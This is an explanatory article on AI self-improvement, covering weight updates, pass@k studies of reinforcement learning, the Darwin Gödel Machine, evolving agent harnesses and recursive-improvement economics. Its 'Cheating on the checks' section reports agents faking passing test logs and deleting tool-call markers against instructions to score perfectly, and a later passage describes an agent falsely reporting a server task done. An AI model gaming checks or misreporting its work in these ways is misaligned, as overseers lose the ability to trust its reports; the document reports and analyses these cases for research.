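One case shows how a rule and weight updates can work together. Kimi-K2.5 had to add a deployment record with four fields to a file. It had a rule for how to write the time, but it still left out the list of changes. After the weight updates, it filled in all four fields correctly. Training made the model better at working with files but slightly reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

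However, Xia and colleagues never tested weight updates without rules, so the extra 12 or 13 points don't measure what training achieves alone. The new weights may contain the lessons, or they may only make the model better at following rules in its context. Running the updated model with an empty rule library would help distinguish these possibilities. Keeping most of the gain would mean the model's unassisted ability had improved, while a drop back towards 21% would mean the gain depended on the rules.

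The test was also a simulation that the researchers wrote themselves, and they caution that the gains may not be the same size in real use.

### Weight updates in products

Research systems such as MetaClaw retrain themselves as people use them, but developers train most agents based on language models once and then ship them unchanged, according to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*. That general remark dates from around the time MetaClaw appeared and does not establish what any particular vendor does in late 2026.

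Cursor's Composer, which is retrained frequently, is a documented exception, but even its weights do not change in the middle of an answer. A user's correction goes into a shared pool of training data, and any benefit reaches all users at once in a later release. Other vendors may also train later models on conversations, but this does not change the model in use.

An assistant that applies a correction a minute later probably still has the correction in its context. If it applies a personal preference the next day, it is more likely to be using a stored note than to have been retrained, unless the vendor has documented retraining for individual users.

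## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

A lasting change in the weights may add a new ability or only make the model more reliable. Suppose a coding assistant fixes a certain kind of bug in 5% of its attempts before training and 60% after. It could already fix the bug before training, so training may only have made it more reliable.

Researchers distinguish greater reliability from a new ability by comparing how the trained model and the *base model* (the same model before that training) perform when given many attempts at each problem. Most of these studies focus on reinforcement learning in which an answer key or a program supplies the rewards.

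### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For the old coding assistant, *p* is 0.05, so 64 attempts give 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

| Attempts (*k*) | Model that succeeds 5% of the time | Model that succeeds 60% of the time | Model that never succeeds |
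|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 19% | 97% | 0% |
| 16 | 56% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 64 | 96% | over 99.9% | 0% |

Training seems to have added 55 percentage points with one attempt, but the difference shrinks to about 4 points with 64 attempts. If the old model had never been able to fix the bug, the gap would have stayed wide no matter how many attempts it got.

In practice, nobody knows *p*. Researchers run the model *n* times on a problem, count the *c* correct answers, and estimate pass@*k* with a formula from Chen and colleagues (2021):

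pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct answer. With 3 correct answers in 64 attempts, the formula gives a pass@8 of about 33.5%. Using 3/64 as *p* in the simpler formula gives 31.9%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate is 1 if the model succeeded at least once and 0 if it never did.

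A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average of the pass@*k* scores for its problems. If the base model catches up with the trained model as *k* grows, training has probably made the model more reliable. If the trained model stays ahead, it may be solving problems that the base model cannot.

### Why a model learns little from problems it always fails

There is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to improve reliability above all. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it for GRPO, a widely used method. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*:

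advantage = (reward − group's average reward)/(group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the right one. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0, so the rewards provide no signal for changing the model.

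If *G* is the number of answers in a group, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*

When a model attempts each problem eight times during training, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is about 34% for a problem it solves 5% of the time, 8% for one it solves 1% of the time, and less than 0.1% for one it solves once in 10,000 attempts. Training therefore mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds now and then.

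This argument covers only what the model learns from the problem it keeps failing, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. Practice on other problems also changes the weights, and something the model learns there may help with this one. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

### The evidence for greater reliability

The best-known experiments are by Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Cai and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning in these experiments often raised a model's success rate on a single attempt but did not increase the number of problems it could solve given many attempts, and sometimes reduced it. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mainly made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach.

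In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. They ran the base and trained versions of two Qwen3 models 512 times on each of 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Attempts | 4B model, base | 4B model, trained | 8B model, base | 8B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
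| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

The smaller model led by more than 8 points up to 64 attempts and then lost its lead. A researcher who stopped at 64 might have concluded that training had added new abilities.

One likely reason the trained model gains less from extra attempts is that its attempts resemble one another. In 16 answers to the same problem, the smaller base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model only 3.2. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". The number of different final answers also fell, from 9.4 to 8.0.

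Zhang and colleagues then looked for the decisions that explained the trained model's higher success rate. They let the base model write each solution but replaced its next token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different ones. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the success rate at one attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%. That word is unlikely to add any mathematical knowledge, so that part of the gain must have come from skills the base model already had.

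The remaining gain was harder to reproduce. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places, its success rate dropped to 4.5%. Sharpening, which favours answers the base model is already likely to give, brought no consistent gain on AIME. On an easier set of 500 problems, it produced 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. So even if training adds only reliability, it does more than amplify the model's most likely answers. The answer key probably matters here, because training can use it to reward a good solution that the base model was unlikely to produce.

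Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards, and ran the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5% with one attempt, 60% with four and 91% with 16.

The result is clear for these problems, but the test was unlikely to reveal a new ability. The researchers chose problems that the base model had failed in a single attempt, using the most probable token at every step. A model can solve many such problems given more attempts, especially easy ones. Problems that the base model had failed hundreds of times would have been a harder test.

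Du and colleagues also found that much of an early gain can come from better formatting. They graded the answers of another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways. The strict grader accepted a correct answer only if the model had marked it in the required format, while the lenient one ignored the format. A short period of training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy changed much less, so the model had mainly learned to use the required format.

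To check this, the researchers added a fixed pattern to the base model's internal activity as it answered, without changing its weights. The pattern strengthened the features that training had strengthened most, which related to things like line breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2%, slightly higher than after training.

After another 2,000 training steps, the model's lenient accuracy in mathematics had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest gain in reasoning. The 29 problems came from a different model, so they don't indicate whether the base model could have achieved the same gain with more attempts.

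### The evidence for new abilities

Agents that use tools may be different, because they can combine several actions into a plan. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. An agent has to search for the film, find the director's name, and then search for the director. If it can search only once, more attempts will not help unless it guesses. Zhai and colleagues therefore extended pass@*k* to pass@(*k*, *T*), where *T* is the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each attempt.

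They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 search questions with reinforcement learning, then gave the base and trained models 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching. There were 100 test questions of each kind:

| Kind of question | Solved by base model | Solved by trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
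| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the two-step questions in the last row, the trained model did slightly worse than the base model when each had one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. If training had only made the model more reliable, its lead would have started large and shrunk with more attempts.

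However, the lead rests on very few questions. If training had made no difference, each of the six questions whose result changed would have been equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split of 5 to 1 or 6 to 0, in either direction, would then occur in 14 of 64 cases, so an exact sign test gives a p-value of about 0.22, which is weak evidence. Combining both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses and a p-value of about 0.04, but that figure is less reliable if the decision to combine them came after seeing the results.

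Zhai and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison with supervised training, in which the model imitated expert solutions to the same 200 questions. On the two-step questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitating model did not, and the reverse happened only once (p ≈ 0.02). This evidence is better, but it supports only the claim that practice with rewards worked better than imitation. It does not establish that practice took the model beyond what the base model could do. The imitating model gained three questions and lost seven relative to the base model, which could also be chance (p = 0.34).

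Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of searches that each model tried in 64 attempts. The base model averaged 40, the model trained with rewards 46, and the model trained by imitation only 15. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the search queries in the reward-trained model's successful attempts, and lower probability to the reasoning about the results. They conclude that training shifted probability towards strategies that the base model already had. If so, their claim that some questions were out of the base model's reach "at any sampling budget" is too strong, because with enough attempts the base model would eventually use those strategies too.

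Cai and colleagues tried to work around missing rewards. They ran each of five models 256 times on a set of training problems to find the ones it rarely or never solved. Another model then wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems in each of three rounds. The researchers trained each of the five models on these solutions, then used ordinary reinforcement learning.

The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over the models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models left a total of 538 test problems unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of them. Because 350 problems remained unsolved after training, the trained models must also have failed about 38 that the base models had solved.

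These gains are much larger than those of Zhai and colleagues, but the numbers call for caution. The base models did surprisingly badly. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 12% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, while in the tests by Zhang and colleagues the base version of that model solved about 20% in a single attempt. The settings, such as a tight length limit, may have prevented the models from finishing their answers, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to finish in time. Cai and colleagues also list 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its scores imply about 53. Without that model, the total is 173 out of 452.

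Even if the gains are real, they don't all come from the model's own practice. The worked solutions brought in methods that the model had not found in 256 attempts. Cai and colleagues compare the full procedure only with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much the worked solutions would have achieved alone. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a small amount of outside help can start a model learning from problems it would otherwise keep failing.

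*KARL*, the Databricks report on search agents, makes a stronger claim for reinforcement learning alone. After three rounds of training on biomedical questions, the best of two reports by the trained agent scored higher on average than the best of 16 by the base model, GLM 4.5 Air. Databricks describes this as solving problems in two attempts that the base model could not solve in 16. But the scores give partial credit for each expected point a report covers. An agent that covered a few more points in every report would produce the same result, even if it solved no question that the base model couldn't.

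Databricks also looked at individual questions that ask for a person or thing matching several clues. The base model failed some of these in all 16 attempts, and the trained agent solved 37.2% of those at least once in 16 attempts. Databricks had left these questions out of the training, so what the agent learned from other questions must have helped.

Some of the 37.2% would probably have changed without training. If the base model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16 attempts, with no training. *KARL*'s comparison doesn't include a second run of the base model, which would show how many questions move from "unsolved" to "solved" by luck.

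*KARL* also reports that the base model often used all 200 steps on these questions without settling on an answer. The median attempt took 50 steps in the first round's training data, which came from the base model, and 20 in the data from the agent after that round. The agent also became better at summarising its earlier searches when the context filled up. When Databricks had the base model search and the trained agent write the summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. With the roles reversed, it was 46%, and with the trained agent in both roles it was 57%. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from keeping the right information, which the base model could already do, though less well.

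### What pass@k cannot show

No number of failures proves that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a model fails *n* times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. For the numbers of attempts in these studies, the limits are:

| Failures in a row | Success rate that is still possible | Study that used this number |
|---|---|---|
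| 16 | 17% | *KARL* |
| 64 | 4.6% | Zhai and colleagues |
| 256 | 1.2% | Cai and colleagues |

A question that *KARL* lists as unsolved could thus be one that the base model gets right one time in six. A more basic difficulty is that a language model usually gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any answer. Many systems discard the least probable tokens, but then which problems count as "impossible" depends partly on the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that pass@*k* with a limited number of attempts does not show everything a model can generate.

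Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. On questions with two possible answers, five random guesses include the right one 97% of the time. When the base model catches up at large *k*, some of its successes may therefore be luck or faulty reasoning that happened to end at the right answer. One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. According to Cai and colleagues, studies that do so, including one by Wen and colleagues (2025), report more favourable results for reinforcement learning.

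Checking the reasoning takes more work, and it can be unreliable if a language model does the checking. Problems that are hard to answer correctly by chance, such as writing a program that has to pass many tests, avoid some of this difficulty.

Pass@*k* also doesn't measure whether anyone could use the correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, it will need about a week of computing on average, and somebody has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. That may be feasible with an automatic test, but is practically impossible without one. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the user can solve a problem they couldn't solve in practice before, even though the base model could in principle have solved it.

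### Where the two camps agree

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhai and colleagues, who argue that training expands what agents can do, explain their result as a shift in probability among existing strategies. Cai and colleagues accept Yue and colleagues' finding for ordinary reinforcement learning and propose a way to overcome the limit it describes. On the other side, Du and colleagues accept that longer training can improve reasoning. Like Cai and colleagues, they cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who report new abilities after prolonged training.

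Both camps can also accept that a model learns nothing from the rewards on a problem while all its attempts fail. To learn, it needs an occasional success, outside help, or practice on other problems that carries over. They still disagree about how often such practice carries over and how rare success must be before it makes sense to call the ability missing.

New abilities are especially hard to distinguish from more reliable ones when tasks are long. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time. In a test with 64 attempts, the base model would have only a 6% chance of succeeding even once. The improvement would therefore probably count as a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step.

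## Systems that rewrite their own program or help train a successor

An AI system that can write code can also work on the code behind AI systems. It may edit its own harness, which changes *H* while the weights *W* stay frozen. Or it may edit the code that trains a new model. The new model then gets better weights, but the model that did the editing does not change.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change increased its expected utility. In practice, nobody can prove this for an agent built on a language model. An extra testing tool, for example, might help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes by experiment instead of requiring a proof.

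### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a harness written in Python. It repeats six steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains a single simple agent.
2. *Propose a change.* The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and describes a feature that would help.
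3. *Rewrite.* The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. *Test.* The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. *Archive.* The system stores every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.
6. *Branch again.* The next parent can be any agent in the archive.

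The system favours agents with high scores and few offspring when it chooses a parent. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring has a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has one offspring has a weight of 0.15, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from concentrating on one line of descent. The best agent in the main experiment had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always discarded agents weaker than their parents would have lost that line.

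The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%. Luck probably explains part of the difference, because an agent that happens to do well on those 50 tasks is more likely to be ranked best. The SWE-bench score comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

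Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The agents became able to view selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Several attempts are more likely than one to include a solution, so a harness that picks the right attempt can turn occasional success into more reliable success without any training.

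To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original simple agent made all the changes, and its gains levelled off early. A version that kept only the latest working agent also did worse than the full system. These comparisons support the idea that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code.

However, the model's weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the earlier Gödel Agent (2024) and the later Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

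AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the better ones. If the target is a scheduling program, the search produces a better scheduling program, but AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays the same, so it would be no better at searching the next time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the improved program makes the next change.

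### Using the same program with other models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evolved agents worked in settings outside the search:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
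| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The improvements carried over in every case, but the gains varied widely. The same code added 10 points with o3-mini and 40.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, so the simple tools probably limited its score. Deleting the new harness would remove the whole gain, but its size depends on what the model can do with the tools.

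These models are old, and a stronger one might need less help. But *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains with more recent models. Its system, Recuris, tracks which goals of a task remain unfinished and selects stored skills accordingly. After failures, it repairs the skills, the tracking or the checks. It keeps only repairs that fix the failed tasks without lowering performance on a separate set. On retail tasks, Recuris raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 58.3% to 76.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 72.4% to 87.9%. These figures compare the complete system with the model's ordinary agent, so part of the gain comes from the researchers' design rather than the system's own repairs.

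### Cheating on the checks

A system that keeps whatever changes score well can keep some that raise its score without making it better. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes two such problems.

In the first, the agent was supposed to run tests on its code but sometimes wrote a fake log instead, showing that the tests had passed. The log then became part of its context, and the agent went on as if its code had been tested.

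Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. They had the harness add special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. A model that invented a tool call tended to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. Each agent attempted three tasks, and the highest possible average score was 2.

Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the checker found nothing wrong.

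The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the program was not hidden. They caught this case by reading the archive's record of code changes. The cheating agent would have ranked as the best one on score alone.

### What a transferred harness leaves behind

The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a very simple harness, so many of its improvements were likely to help any model. Changes to a harness that starts out better may suit one model in particular. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested such a harness with a different model.

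Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed and selected changes to the harness code over twenty rounds, with up to five proposals per round. Claude Opus 5.5 solved the tasks for the first ten rounds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved them for the last ten. The weights of both models stayed fixed.

Some of the continued runs received a record of the earlier improvements. For each problem, it listed the suspected cause, the changes made and the reasons for them, the tasks they were expected to fix, and what actually happened. The scores below are Gemini's on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

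| Tasks | Plain harness at the start | Plain harness after 10 rounds | Opus harness at the start | Opus harness after 10 rounds, no record | Opus harness after 10 rounds, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16.4 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Text classification | 78.3 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Office work | 73.9 | 83.0 | 68.4 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Engineering design | 39.1 | 40.9 | 34.8 | 42.6 | 50.4 |

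Gemini did worse with the harness evolved for Opus than with the plain one in all four areas. After ten more rounds without the record, the evolved harness still scored below the plain harness's final score in three areas. With the record, it scored highest in all four.

Opus improved partly because some of the code suited it. In coding, the routines for running commands worked with both models, but the repairs for badly formatted output depended on the mistakes each model tended to make. The record helped Gemini, the optimiser, decide which parts to keep and which to revise. Listing only the suspected causes produced scores between those of the other two continued runs, so the reasons and results also helped.

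A related experiment used Gemini for every task and changed only the benchmark. In one example from the first benchmark, the agent had to set up a server that a user could log in to. It did not create the user's account, tested the server with a different account and reported that the task was finished. The optimiser then added checks that had to pass before the agent could finish, and success on this task rose from one in five attempts to all five.

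The second benchmark included a routing problem where a valid solution could still be much too expensive. With the record, the optimiser kept the existing checks and added one for solution quality. Without it, the optimiser repeatedly changed the existing checks, twice had to repair them because they stopped the agent from finishing, and wrongly attributed the checks to its own first round. However, the new quality check did not fix either of the tasks it was meant for, so the example is better evidence of how the record influenced the changes than of why the score was higher.

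The transferred harness had already been through ten rounds with Opus, so comparing it with the plain harness is not entirely fair. Comparing the two continued runs is fairer, because they had the same starting code and the same number of rounds. But each result comes from one run, and the 3.6-point advantage in coding amounts to six more successes in 165 attempts.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran ten repeats of the experiment in which the coding benchmark changes. The run with the record finished ahead in nine of the ten pairs, by an average of 2.4 points (p = 0.003). This is good evidence that the record helps when the tasks change, but the evidence that it helps when the model changes is still preliminary.

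Another test found that replacing the model usually raised scores far more than improving the harness around it. With the plain harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.8% on a coding benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash 70.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 87.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 89.7%. Passing the harness and the record from each model to the next added between 3 and 7 points to these scores. Argon did slightly better when it started again from the plain harness, reaching a final score of 95.6% instead of 94.8%.

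### Agents that edit training code

An agent can also help create the next model. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a small-scale example. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training and checks the result, then uses what happened to choose the next change. In the notation of the first section:

training code ~ P(code | goal, earlier results; *W*)

*W*ₙₑᵥᵥ = train(training code, data, computing power)

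The weights of the agent's model stay *W*. *W*ₙₑᵥᵥ belongs to the small model, which keeps its gain even if someone deletes the agent and all its notes. The self-improvement loop would close only if the new model wrote the training code in the next round. The new model would not have to learn from the old one's answers, as it does in self-training.

People choose the goal and the measure of success in autoresearch. A fixed measure makes it possible to test many changes automatically, but testing many changes makes lucky results likely. If 5% of useless changes appear to help because training results vary randomly, 100 useless changes will produce about five false improvements. Repeating the promising runs would rule out most of these false improvements.

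*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Each task had a score that the agent could try to raise.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of progress.

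These findings are compatible. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, Claude finishes its share instantly and everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole would then go

1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

To double the speed this way, Claude would have to take half the work over from people and do it instantly. The calculation is rough because the 26% may not measure time, and Claude may also speed up work that people lead.

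OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company's AI has reached the level of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

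According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI made a more specific claim in July 2026, advertising that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's technical report on the models, does not mention this contribution. If the claim is right, the work benefited Luna but did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's own weights.

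### An independent test of AI research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could handle research that has no ready-made score. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences could test this, but acceptance depends heavily on chance. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had separate committees review the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting ten gives a 65% chance that at least one is accepted.

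The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, and the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, could judge the results. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, extra computing power for experiments and web access.

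The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents proposed ideas similar to those of the human researchers, but the logs show that they went wrong by rejecting these ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. They also gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both agents spent less than half their budget for the model and stopped hours before their time ran out.

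Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

To check whether the harness was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and got similar results. However, the test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Newer models may also do better. The findings do not contradict the laboratories' figures, because an agent may do a lot of research work while people decide which questions and results are worth pursuing.

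### When progress would sustain itself

A machine able to design better machines may not set off an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good assumed it would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or research may run short of something that AI cannot supply.

Their model starts with *algorithmic efficiency*. If better training methods allow a laboratory to reach the same level of capability with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Higher efficiency produces more capable models, which can help find further improvements. The strength of the whole feedback loop is

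*E* = *a* + *b* · *c*

Here *a* is the percentage change in the yearly improvement in efficiency when efficiency is already 1% higher, excluding help from better AI. *b* is the effect of 1% more capable AI on that yearly improvement, and *c* is the effect of 1% higher efficiency on AI capability.

If *E* is above 1, efficiency growth speeds up even with the same number of researchers and the same computing power. If it is below 1, growth slows unless those inputs increase. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage each year.

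For example, let *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but a value of *a* below 1 fits the evidence from industries such as agriculture and semiconductors, where ideas have become harder to find. Then *E* = 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and AI helps research but doesn't sustain an acceleration. If AI becomes twice as useful for research, *b* rises to 1.2 and *E* to 1.1, which would be enough to sustain one.

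Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at 9% per point and about 4-fold at 15%.

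The estimate therefore suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and the effect seems to be growing. In a note published by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several bottlenecks could keep the loop weak. If agents propose ten times as many experiments but the laboratory can run only as many as before, most of the proposals will have to wait. Shortages of training data or computing power could have a similar effect. Human judgement may also limit progress if agents can do only some parts of research. Kirgis and colleagues observed this kind of limit. AI might also become much better at improving training code without improving equally at other work.

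AI progress can be fast even when a self-improvement loop does not sustain itself, because laboratories also keep adding researchers and computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. The effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is still below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

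Measuring the loop would require data that, for the most part, only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. The share of work that AI leads is close to the share of advances it produces, but not the same measure, because an agent can lead a lot of work that produces few advances.

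## How to test a self-improvement claim

From outside a company, it is hard to tell how much AI speeds up its research. A claim that one particular system has improved itself is easier to check, because a tester can run the system twice on the same tasks, once with the suspected cause of the improvement and once without it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* measures the effect of accumulated experience this way:

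effect = score with the experience − score after a reset

The comparison only works if nothing else differs between the two runs. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), a system with memory scored 1 percentage point higher on a set of multiple-choice questions than the same system without it, when both versions used the same code to read the chosen letter from the model's answer. The lead had appeared to be 37 points because the researchers had fixed that code in only one version. They also found that their harness had been saving notes that nothing ever read, so both versions had run without memory in all their earlier comparisons.

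### Seven tests

| Test | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Erase the store | It comes from the weights, the harness or the web | The system needs its stored material |
| 2. Replace the notes with irrelevant ones of the same length | Having some notes may help, but their content has no proven effect | The content of the notes matters |
| 3. Block web access | The system can do without the live web | The system relies on material it finds online |
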